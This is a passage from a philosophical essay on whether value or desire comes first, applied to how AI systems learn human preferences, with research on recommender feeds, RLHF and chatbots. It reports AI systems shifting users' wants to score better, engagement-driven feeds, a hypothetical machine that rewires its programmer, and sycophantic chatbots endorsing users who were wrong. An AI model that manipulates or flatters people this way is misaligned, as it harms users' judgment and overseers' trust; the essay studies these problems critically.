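Another difficulty is that inquiry can refine a bad desire without making it good. A burglar faces a locked door, imagines himself inside, considers the alarm and the dog, and revises his plan. His new desire has gone through the same stages as Mara's. Dewey could say that the burglar ignored what the theft would do to other people. But if that matters only because the burglar would care about it on reflection, Dewey's view is close to Lewis's. If it matters whether or not he would care, the value was already there, and his inquiry should have discovered it. The American philosopher Morton White in effect put Moore's question to Dewey when he objected that people's desiring something after inquiry doesn't show that they ought to desire it.

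### Worth desiring

Fitting-attitude accounts start from that missing "ought". Brentano held that the good is whatever it is correct to love. In 1948, A. C. Ewing defined it as the fitting object of a pro attitude, meaning desire, approval, admiration or the like. Scanlon later proposed that to be good is to have *other* features that give people reasons to respond favourably. On his view, Mara has reason to want to play the piece because the melody is lovely and her sister would enjoy it. The piece's goodness is just the fact that it has such reason-giving features, not a further reason to want to play it. Philosophers call this the buck-passing account because it passes the job of providing reasons from goodness to those other features.

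In *Value and Reasons to Favour*, Way gives an argument for explaining value in terms of reasons. If an outcome is good in some respect, that respect is also a reason to favour the outcome. The pleasure of smoking, for example, is both something good about it and a reason to want to smoke, though the harm to one's health may outweigh the pleasure in both roles. This match is so regular that it can hardly be an accident, and it needs no further explanation if being good in some respect simply *is* being a reason for people to favour the thing.

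Fitting-attitude accounts mention desire, but they put the fittingness of an attitude, or the reasons for it, before both value and anyone's actual desire. A thing can be desirable in this sense even if nobody ever desires it, just as a bill can be payable even if nobody ever pays it. Perry had to grant some value to a spectacle of suffering that a crowd enjoys, but Ewing could deny that it has any, because enjoying it isn't fitting. Lewis's account also differs from Ewing's, because it is about what people *would* in fact want to want in certain conditions, not what it would be fitting to want.

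The philosopher Krister Bykvist tested this order by imagining a world that contains some happy egrets but never anyone capable of having reasons. The egrets' happiness seems good, but nobody in that world could have a reason to favour it. Way replies that we can think about the egrets from our own world, and that their happiness is a reason for us to prefer their world to one where they are miserable. The reply works, since people often have attitudes to situations they could never be part of.

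W. D. Ross raised a more serious problem in 1939. He argued that admiring something includes thinking it is good, so defining the good as what deserves admiration is circular. The same problem arises for desire if the guise of the good is true. Tenenbaum and Raz made a similar argument against desire-first accounts. McDowell and Wiggins could accept the circularity, but Ewing wanted a definition, so he had to insist that admiration is an emotion that doesn't contain a judgment of goodness.

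### The demon who wants admiration

Suppose that a demon will torture you unless you admire him. You seem to have an excellent reason to admire him, so if being admirable were just a matter of there being reasons to admire something, the demon would be admirable. In Way's version, a demon will destroy the world unless everyone desires another world war, but his threat doesn't make a world war any better. An account that explains value in terms of reasons for attitudes needs some way to exclude such reasons, and philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem.

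In *The Strike of the Demon* (2004), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen changed the story to challenge a natural way of separating the right reasons from the wrong ones. On that view, the right reasons lie in the thing itself, such as a firefighter's courage, and the wrong ones lie in the benefits of having the attitude. Their demon wants people to admire him precisely for his determination to punish anyone who doesn't. That determination is a feature of the demon, just as courage is a feature of the firefighter, so where a reason lies no longer shows whether it is the right kind.

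Way answers that the threat is a reason to *want* to admire the demon, or to try to bring it about, but not a reason to admire him. This fits how people would behave. Thinking about the firefighter's courage can lead Mara to admire the firefighter, but thinking about the torture won't lead her to admire the demon. To admire him, she would have to visit a hypnotist or dwell on whatever good qualities he has.

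Way still has to explain why threats never count as reasons for admiration itself. The obvious explanation is that threats have nothing to do with whether the demon is admirable, but this relies on the value that the account was supposed to explain. Brady (2011), in *New Waves in Metaethics*, reports Ulrike Heuer's view that the problem has solutions but that buck-passers are not entitled to them. A value-first philosopher avoids this difficulty because she can simply say that the demon isn't admirable, so admiring him would be a mistake, even if it might be prudent.

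### Reasons that people give themselves

Each account so far gives a single kind of explanation for everything that people have reason to want, whether it puts value first, puts desire first, or makes each depend on the other. The American philosopher Ruth Chang instead holds a hybrid view. She thinks many reasons come from what is valuable, and nobody can create or cancel these at will, but a person also has reasons that come from what she commits herself to.

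Suppose Mara could spend the summer learning the piano or learning to sail, and neither seems better. A small bonus, such as £20 off the piano lessons, may well not make the piano the better choice, as it would if the two options were exactly equal. Chang describes such options as "on a par". More thought won't show that one is better, but Mara can commit herself to the piano. Chang holds that this commitment gives her a new reason to practise, which she would not have had if she had committed herself to sailing.

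Commitments have this power only where a person's other reasons don't settle the choice. Mara can't make it reasonable to spend the summer watching clips just by committing to it, if her reasons for choosing the piano are much stronger. Chang therefore avoids some of the objections to Perry, who let any interest create value. Chang also speaks of the will rather than desire, since a person can want something strongly without committing to it.

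A critic may wonder how a reason can bind the person who made it. If Mara created it by committing herself, she could presumably get rid of it on the first dull morning. Chang can answer that not feeling like practising is different from giving up a commitment, much as being annoyed with a friend is different from ending the friendship. But at least some of these cases also have a simpler explanation. After a month, Mara has some skill, a teacher who expects her and a sister who is looking forward to June, which are all ordinary reasons to go on. Chang's view requires the commitment to make a difference before anything else has changed, and it isn't obvious that it does.

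### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Choices may change how good things seem. In 1956 the American psychologist Jack Brehm reported an experiment in which 225 women students rated household products, such as a toaster and a desk lamp, on an eight-point scale. Each woman then chose one of two products to keep and rated everything again. When the two had started with similar ratings, the chosen product rose by 0.32 points on average and the rejected one fell by 0.53, widening the gap by 0.85. When one had started with a much higher rating, the gap widened by only 0.37. Women who received a product without choosing it did not change their rating of it. Brehm concluded that people reduce the discomfort of a hard choice by thinking better of what they took and worse of what they gave up.

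For half a century psychologists repeated the experiment in this form. Then in 2010 M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the gap can widen even if nobody's liking changes. Ratings are rough, so a woman might give the toaster and the lamp 5 each when she really likes the toaster at 5.5 and the lamp at 4.5. She will probably choose the toaster. If her second ratings are more accurate, they will show a gap of 1 point that was there all along. Her choice reveals her liking without altering it. Chen and Risen also had people rate things twice *before* choosing. The gap still widened from the first ratings to the second, in favour of what people later chose, so the choice can't have caused it.

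Later researchers used this second procedure as a baseline and looked for any extra widening when people chose after the first rating and before the second. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, that had removed the statistical artefact in this or another way, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). So Brehm was right that choosing changes liking, though his own figures include both that change and the artefact.

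Blind choices avoid the problem. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) asked people to choose between holiday destinations after telling them that the names would flash past too quickly to read. The screen showed only nonsense, so earlier liking couldn't have guided the choice. People rated a destination higher after learning that they had "chosen" it, but not after a computer had chosen it for them. Silver and colleagues (2020) found something similar in seven experiments with 189 infants. Babies who had picked one of two toys later tended to avoid the other, which makes it unlikely that the effect depends on wanting to look sensible.

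The results support half of Wiggins's remark, since they show that things can come to seem better because of what a person has done about them. The other half was never in much doubt, and Brehm assumed it when he expected people to pick the product they had rated higher. But choosing isn't the same as desiring, and the blind choosers had no particular desire for the place they picked. The babies don't fit Chang's account of commitment either, since they may have come to like a toy without putting themselves behind anything.

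These experiments can't show what makes a thing good. If Mara chooses the piano over sailing and her rating of it rises from 6 to 6.5, a desire-first philosopher can say that learning the piano has become a little better for her because she now wants it more. A value-first philosopher can say that the choice made her notice merits it already had, or that it biased her. All three explanations predict the same 6.5, so we can't use the rating to decide which is right.

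## Do machines that learn from people learn what they want or what they value?

Machines that learn about people mostly rely on the same kinds of evidence as Brehm's experiment, where the women chose between household products and rated them. A video service records which clips Mara watches to the end, and a company training a chatbot asks people which of two answers is better. In both cases a program turns the evidence into scores, and the machine then searches for outputs that score highly.

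### Scores from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to do well according to a reward function, which gives each outcome a number. A reward function is easy to write for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but hard to write for cleaning a table. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a program instead observes what people do and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the largest published application they know of, which used 110 million trips from Google Maps. It estimated how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

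People don't always do what is best even by their own standards, so engineers usually assume only that people choose better actions more often. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the common version of this assumption, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × the action's value), where exp is the exponential function. β measures how reliably a person picks the better action. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best action.

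Suppose Mara picks clips over the piano on 73% of evenings. With two options, the formula gives the probability of clips as 1/(1 + exp(−β × d)), where d is the value of clips minus the value of the piano. If β is 1, then d has to be about 1, because exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73. The program therefore scores clips about 1 point above the piano. Her choices fit scores of 1 and 0 as well as 101 and 100, since only the difference affects the probability. If β were 2, a difference of half a point would give the same 73%.

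An action's value usually includes what it leads to later, which creates another ambiguity. Mara may enjoy clips 1 point more than the piano and not mind being tired the next day, or she may enjoy them 3 points more, but being tired takes away 2. Both explanations give a difference of 1. On a holiday when she can sleep late, the first still predicts clips on 73% of evenings, while the second predicts a difference of 3 and clips on 95%. Rawat and Rust explain that, without further assumptions, many reward functions fit the same behaviour and may predict different behaviour when circumstances change. Observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can remove this ambiguity, so observing Mara on holiday would help, provided she chooses as the formula assumes.

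### Scores from comparisons

Preference learning starts with comparisons. A person picks one of two items, and the program finds scores that make her picks likely. It assumes that she chooses x over y with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is x's score minus y's. This is the logistic function, and it matches the formula for Mara's evenings with β set to 1.

Chatbot developers use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict their picks, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. Some developers also use written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model uses these principles to compare pairs of answers, and its picks replace some of the human ones. A principle such as "be honest" is more likely to express what its writers value than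 what they feel like at the time. But the model's picks depend on how it applies the principle, and developers turn them into scores in the same way as human picks.

The scores a program learns can depend on when people make their comparisons. Suppose someone asks Mara at breakfast which of two past evenings she is happier to have had, and she picks the piano evening 88% of the time. The logistic function of 2 is 0.88, so the piano scores 2 points above clips, although her choices at night put clips 1 point above the piano. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different attitudes, and the formula doesn't determine which one to serve.

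### Wanting, valuing or habit?

The 1 point from Mara's evenings could measure any of three things. She may feel more drawn to the clips. She may have decided that rest is worth more to her than music. Or she may open the app without thinking and play the piano only when her phone battery is flat. In all three cases, she would watch clips on 73% of evenings.

The other 27% can also mean different things. Rawat and Rust point out that economists use the same formula but assume a person always chooses what is best for her at that moment, given passing influences that observers can't see. On this reading, Mara wanted the piano more on those evenings. Some machine learning researchers instead treat such choices as errors, which would mean she wanted clips every night and sometimes failed to act on it.

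Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a video service to the host of a party. A guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The host can't tell just from watching the guest eat whether the guest loves crisps or is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side has some probability of going on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. Suppose Mara's reflective side has had enough, but each clip has an 80% chance of setting off the next. She will then watch four more clips on average (0.8/0.2). If the service finds clips that raise the chance to 90%, she will watch nine more on average (0.9/0.1). A service that measured success by the length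 of her visits would count this as an improvement, even if the people running it wanted to please her.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's actual ones. That seems right about Mara, but they assume it and could not have learned it from how long people watch.

### Opposite goals and opposite errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They separate a person's reward function, which represents her goals, from her "planner", which turns those goals into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions and has to work out both.

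Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer may choose the planner freely, because the observer can choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the goals are. A more troubling way to fit the same behaviour is to reverse both the goals and the planning. If Mara watches clips every night, at least three explanations fit.

| Mara's goal | How she plans | What she does |
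|---|---|---|
| Clips | She does what best serves her goal | Watches clips |
| The piano | She does what worst serves her goal | Watches clips |
| None | She does the same thing whatever her goal | Watches clips |

The reversal also works for the 73%, because the formula depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value. A β of 1 with clips 1 point ahead gives the same probability as a β of −1 with the piano 1 point ahead. Engineers assume that β is positive, which nobody could discover from the choices alone.

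More observation wouldn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and the problem remains. This makes it different from the ambiguity about Mara's tiredness, which a holiday could resolve.

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit the data equally well, but that rule would probably not pick out the realistic explanation of Mara's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Given a description of what Mara does, it takes very little extra code to say that she wants exactly that. Reversing an explanation only adds two minus signs, so the perverse Mara is about as simple as the sensible one. A realistic explanation must include the size of each of her biases in each situation, so it would probably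 be longer than either. They argue for this last claim but don't prove it, and their results also assume a programming language without odd built-in shortcuts.

An obvious objection is that people do this all the time. Mara's sister knows that Mara isn't trying to waste her evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They compare this to Hume's point that no set of facts about how things are implies how they ought to be.

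Few people would object to assuming that Mara doesn't always do the opposite of what she wants. The more important assumption is one that would let a machine distinguish two ordinary possibilities: that she prefers clips, or that she prefers the piano but gives in to temptation. The guise of the good can't distinguish them, because a clip can look good to her in either case. We could ask Mara, but her answer is more behaviour, and to learn from it a machine has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. These assumptions are reasonable, though Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that even the order of questions affects what people say about their values.

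### More data and better questions

Research from 2025 and 2026 deals with parts of this problem, and much of it tries to interpret single acts more carefully. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), for instance, allows for the possibility that someone who scrolls past an item may dislike it or may just be busy or distracted. It proposes up to three interpretations of each such event and keeps a long-term preference only if enough other evidence supports it. The threshold is 20 pieces of evidence for a preference that people have expressed explicitly and 50 for one that is only implicit. This should remove much of the noise, but Mara's late nights watching clips are not noise. Fifty of them would support a preference that she would be glad to lose.

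Asking people has its own difficulties, because they can misjudge what drives their choices. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compares people's stated reasons for wanting help with writing with what predicted their choices. Participants ranked urgency as most important, but it had almost no relation to what they chose. The effort a task required was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.6, yet only 32% of people mentioned it afterwards, while 66% mentioned urgency. The average ranks of urgency and effort were close, at 2.06 and 2.18, so people weren't badly wrong about effort. People can also be wrong about what causes their choices without being wrong about what they value. Someone may sincerely think that help should go to urgent tasks and still ask for it whenever a task is tedious.

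Behaviour also depends on beliefs. Mara may avoid the piano on some nights because she thinks the neighbour is at home. The older results show that behaviour does not fully reveal an agent's goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends those results to the agent's whole model of how the world works. An observer who is unsure of both the goals and the model is even less able to predict what the agent will do in new conditions.

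A person may also still be finding out what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone learn. In one of their models, the learner's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero over time, but nothing else is known about how she learns. The observer can then do well by guessing that her best option is whatever she chose last, but can't reliably learn how much better that option is. If Mara tries several hobbies and settles on the piano, her choices may look the same whether she likes it slightly or enormously more than sailing. In a second model, the learner chooses by the exponential formula, and her estimates of value approach the truth. The observer can then also recover the differences in value by counting how often she picks each option, because she picks a worse option more often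 when it is close in value to the best one.

Both models assume that the learner has fixed tastes to discover and that her choices get closer to them. The second assumption rules out the perverse Mara, and may also rule out the real one if her choices at midnight never improve.

Some people try to correct a machine by changing their own behavior. In a model from *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user's reflective side decides whether to start on what an algorithm offers, her impulsive side determines how long she stays, and the algorithm optimizes for longer stays. Suppose clips keep Mara for 10 minutes on average and piano lessons for 4. If she accepts every lesson, she has to refuse more than 60% of clips before lessons yield more time per offer, because accepting 40% of clips would average 4 minutes per offer, the same as lessons. Even on an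 evening when a clip would do her no harm, she might have to refuse it to influence what she sees later, so her choices partly express what she wants the machine to infer about her.

A machine could instead try to infer the motives behind what people do. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that does this and reports some of its errors. The system told one participant that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and implied that this was bad for him. He wondered whether he had a problem, then decided the tension was real but nothing was wrong with it. The system had judged how he ought to live, which can't be inferred from a record of what he did.

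### Wants that a machine can change

A machine that shows people things, or talks to them, can change their wants as well as learn them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) therefore recommends following people over time, since measuring their preferences once can't show that those preferences are drifting. But following people over time doesn't settle which preferences the machine should satisfy.

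Suppose Mara rates an evening at the piano 6 and currently rates an evening of clips 2. A system finds that two evenings of carefully chosen clips will shift her tastes, after which she will rate such evenings 9. It can leave her tastes as they are or change them. The totals over ten evenings depend on whether they are scored by her current tastes or her changed ones.

| Who scores the evenings | Ten evenings of piano | Ten evenings of clips |
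|---|---|---|
| Mara as she is at the start | 60 | 20 |
| Mara as she is at the end | 60 | 90 |
| Mara as she is on each evening | 60 | 76 |

In the last row, she rates the first two evenings of clips at 2 each and the other eight at 9 each. A system that scores this way and plans four evenings ahead would not change her, since clips would total 22 and the piano 24. If it plans five evenings ahead, it will change her, since clips would total 31 and the piano 30.

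*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of scoring in such cases and finds flaws in all of them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues think recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to scoring each moment by what the person wants at that moment. Standard training on human feedback resembles scoring by what the person wants afterward, because people judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or persuades them into approving of it therefore scores well.

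Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably prevent this. In another of their examples, a misleading headline gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system will choose the headline if it plans only one step ahead, but not if it plans further.

Scoring by the earlier self seems safer and protects Mara's piano, but it would also protect wants that she would be better off losing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of unhealthy ways of thinking, and keeps encouraging them. This way of scoring can also change people. Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has always wanted to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

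That leaves Mara's reflective wants. If she thought calmly about the offer beforehand, she would probably refuse it, because she doesn't want to become someone who would rather watch clips. Lewis's theory of value would suggest this answer, and it seems right. But telling a machine to score by reflective wants isn't enough, because what a person wants on reflection can depend on what she wanted when she began reflecting. After the shift, Mara might think just as calmly and be glad that she no longer bothers with scales. Someone has to decide whether to use her reflection from before or after the shift, and Carroll and colleagues describe any such choice of a privileged set of wants as normative.

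We can't make that decision from the numbers alone. A boy might rate an evening of computer games at 6 and piano practice at 2, but rate practice at 9 after a short course of lessons. His table would be the same as Mara's, with games in place of the piano and practice in place of clips. Yet most people would approve of the lessons and object to what the system does to Mara. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about an example in which a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist. They argue that the influence can seem desirable when the same figures come with a different story.

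They also propose a cautious rule, under which a system may act only if every version of the person that could result rates the outcome at least as highly as what would have happened had the system done nothing. Mara's earlier self would veto the clips, and the boy would also veto his lessons. In many of their examples, the rule prevents the system from acting at all.

### Two calculators

A more extreme version of the problem shows what is wrong with treating whatever people come to want as the goal. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a programmer who builds a powerful machine on the principle "Do what I want." The programmer weakly wants something that is hard to get. The machine could earn 20 points by supplying it, but instead it alters the programmer so that he strongly wants something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and earns 60 points by making a lot of them.

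Yudkowsky thought that no one could repair this design. If the machine may not modify the programmer, it may not talk to him either, since talking to people changes them. If the programmer bans particular methods, the machine will look for others. He offered this as a general rule, without a proof, and it is too strong. The cautious rule, which gives the programmer's present self a veto, would prevent the plan with the iron atoms, but the machine may then be unable to do much.

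Yudkowsky explained the underlying mistake by describing two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", the first works out what 2 + 3 is. The second works out what it will display, so whatever it displays is correct. He thought that people are like the first calculator. When they wonder what they should do, they ask what will keep their friends from harm, or how everyone could have more fun, not what they will end up wanting. He wrote the essay partly to reject the suggestion that "I should do this" means "I would try to do this if I were fully informed".

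His argument is a serious problem for Perry. If any interest gives its object value, changing Mara so that clips satisfy her at 9 creates more value than leaving her with a piano that satisfies her at 6, unless the change frustrates enough of her other interests or other people's. It is less of a problem for Lewis, who denied that different things would have been valuable if people had had different dispositions. A desire-first philosopher can say that value depends on what people are actually disposed to want, and that no later change to those dispositions will make iron atoms good. So whether value or desire comes first, a machine should not treat Mara's altered wants as proof that it has done well.

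Yet Yudkowsky didn't think people should keep all their present wants. He allowed that arguments can change what we care about most, and even what we count as a good argument. A friend might persuade Mara to give up the piano by pointing out that it is hurting her wrist. A video service might get her to give it up by showing her a thousand well-chosen clips. She might rate her evenings afterwards at 9 in either case, and a machine that had only her ratings could not distinguish the friend's influence from the service's.

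## What happens when a system gives people what they want but do not value?

If Mara rates her evenings of clips at 9, a machine that has only her ratings will count them as a success. Checking whether she wants the clips without valuing them requires another measure to compare with the ratings. Several teams of researchers have looked for one, and their findings often disagree with what people click on or rate highly. In Mara's case, such a disagreement could mean that she wants the clips without valuing them, as she thinks at midnight. It could also mean that she just has two wants, one for a clip now and one for a clear head tomorrow, without any thought about what is worthwhile.

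### Feeds that follow clicks

In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether users wanted to see the posts it picked. In their study, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants went through both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

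Overall, people rated tweets from the engagement ranking 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from the chronological list, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. They also thought the people who wrote those political tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. The differences in preference are small. Still, Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so time spent seems a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

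The survey asked people what they wanted to see, not what they thought was worth seeing. It therefore compares the wants people show in their behaviour with the wants they report after considering a single tweet. Mara might say no to angry tweets because she thinks they are worthless, or just because they spoil her breakfast.

Milli and her colleagues also used these answers to build a hypothetical feed for each person, keeping the ten tweets the person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the engagement feed. The small pool of tweets may have included few civil ones from opponents.

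A value-first philosopher can say that people's considered answers do not settle what is valuable, since people may approve of hostility that does nobody any good. Perry, who held that any interest creates value, could criticise the same feed because it is based only on the reader's interests and leaves out those of the people under attack.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the difference between wanting and valuing. Its experiment, with 6,488 participants, compared recommendations based on a person's actual preferences with recommendations based on what she would ideally want. The recommendations based on ideals got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and were more likely to say their time had been well spent.

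Ideal preferences resemble what Lewis called valuing, which is wanting to want something. A follower of Lewis can say that these recommendations were better because they gave people what they wanted to want. A value-first philosopher can say that people's ideals are opinions about what is worth their time, and that people felt better off because these opinions were roughly right. Both philosophers would expect people to feel better off, so the result doesn't favour either view. Some participants may also have just enjoyed being treated as the people they hoped to be.

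Asking people can help even when a system only needs to predict what they will like. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that when members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, guessed how they would rate particular films, a single guess predicted the later rating better than all the site's machine signals combined. Adding the guess to those signals cut the forecasting error by a quarter. Part of the reason may be that most of the films came from the hundred that the system had ranked highest for that member, so it had little basis for distinguishing among them. But a member can correctly predict that she will give a silly thriller five stars and still wish she had spent the evening on something else.

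### Liking it less and missing it more

A single click or rating can't show how a want develops. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month. They ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults to study "relationship-seeking" chatbots, which joke, express simulated emotions, confide in users and show an interest in them.

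The researchers needed versions of one chatbot that differed only in how friendly they were. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes the activity inside the model, on thousands of pairs of replies to the same messages. One reply in each pair was warm and personal, and the other was cool and formal. Adding the vector makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cool ones more likely. A multiplier, λ, controls the strength. The researchers add the whole vector at λ = 1 and subtract it at λ = −1, and the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual at λ = 0. Written instructions can also make a chatbot friendlier, but users can get it to ignore them, which they could hardly do with the vector. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies stayed coherent.

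In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ from −1 to 1 and a topic, either personal matters or British politics. The 1,506 people in the other trial had one session and answered further questions about a month later.

After every conversation, people in the main trial rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was from 0 to 100. Once a week, they rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Before and after the month, they said how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future. Kirk and colleagues treat the likeability and engagement ratings as measures of liking, and sadness and the intention to seek AI companionship as signs of wanting. The table shows how much higher the average for each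 measure was for the friendly versions (λ above 0) than for the cool ones (λ below 0).

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the friendly versions and rose by 0.19 for the cool ones. Sadness at the end of the week rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the friendlier ones.

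Individuals differed. Over time, 45% of participants came to like the chatbot more and miss it more, while 18% liked it less and missed it less. Another 14% liked it more but missed it less. The remaining 23% liked it less but missed it more, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a friendly version instead of a cool one, one more person will join this last group. If those people also discuss personal matters instead of politics, the estimate is one more for every 11.

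Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a friendliness setting of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because the most effusive version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as friendly as their chatbot at λ = 0.28, which is closer to the setting where these effects peaked than to the most effusive one.

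The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking faded. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, not just for a weekend. The four groups depend only on whether each person's scores rose or fell, so a tiny fall counts as much as a large one.

Kirk and colleagues also tried to measure attachment by what people did. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend some unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% stayed. The odds of staying were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. The friendly and cool versions showed no clear difference on average, and some people may have said goodbye only to be polite.

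None of this shows whether people valued the chatbot. Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking" inspired the trials, and valuing is different from both. Two participants might feel equally sad on Friday, but one might think it absurd to miss a program while the other is glad to have found something to care about. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to ask whether they wanted to go on feeling this way.

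The researchers did ask about well-being, using standard questionnaires on anxiety, depression, loneliness and social contact. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a friendly version of the chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the month. Friendliness had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. Across all versions, people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

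A value-first philosopher can say that being understood is part of what makes friendship good, and that participants were starting to miss something that looked like friendship but didn't include being understood. The questionnaire results are consistent with that reading but don't prove it, because ten minutes a day with a human acquaintance might not have changed anyone's loneliness score in a month either.

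Ehrenfels seems committed to the opposite conclusion. He measured a thing's value by how much worse a person feels imagining life without it, so growing sadness should mean that the chatbot was becoming more valuable. But a desire-first philosopher can also ask what the participants wanted. The friendly versions moved people's view of the chatbot 14 points along a scale from "tool" to "friend". If they wanted a friend, more conversations with the chatbot might not satisfy that desire, however much they missed the chatbot.

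### Flattery and the judgment of right and wrong

Raising λ made the steered model friendlier, but also more likely to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Its score on tests of this tendency, called sycophancy, rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. So people may have liked the friendlier versions partly because they were more flattering.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed what users said they had done about 50% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The version of OpenAI's GPT-4o they tested came before the update that drew a public backlash for being overly sycophantic, so flattery was common even without that update.

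Two experiments tested its effects. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read an answer saying they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Flattering compared with critical AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
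|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People also trusted the flattering AI more. They called it fair or objective about as often as other participants described the critical one that way.

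The size of these effects depends on what the researchers compared flattery with. In the second experiment, they instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Part of the difference may therefore come from harsh criticism making people feel guilty rather than flattery making them complacent. People might also prefer a balanced adviser to either version. The researchers asked people about their willingness to make amends but did not check whether they later apologised.

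Flattery seems to have changed participants' judgment and not just their wants. The questions about repair asked whether they *should* apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves, which are questions about what is right. This is therefore a less clear case of people wanting something they don't value than it first appears. Suppose that Mara snaps at her sister, a chatbot tells her she was right to, and she comes to believe it. She now wants the chatbot's answer and approves of it too. Nobody can detect the problem by comparing her wants with her present values, because the answer has brought the two into line.

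On the value-first view, Mara can still be wrong about whether she owes her sister an apology, because the answer doesn't depend on how she feels after talking to a chatbot. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gave the researchers some independent evidence of who was in the wrong, though a crowd can be mistaken. They had no such evidence about the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

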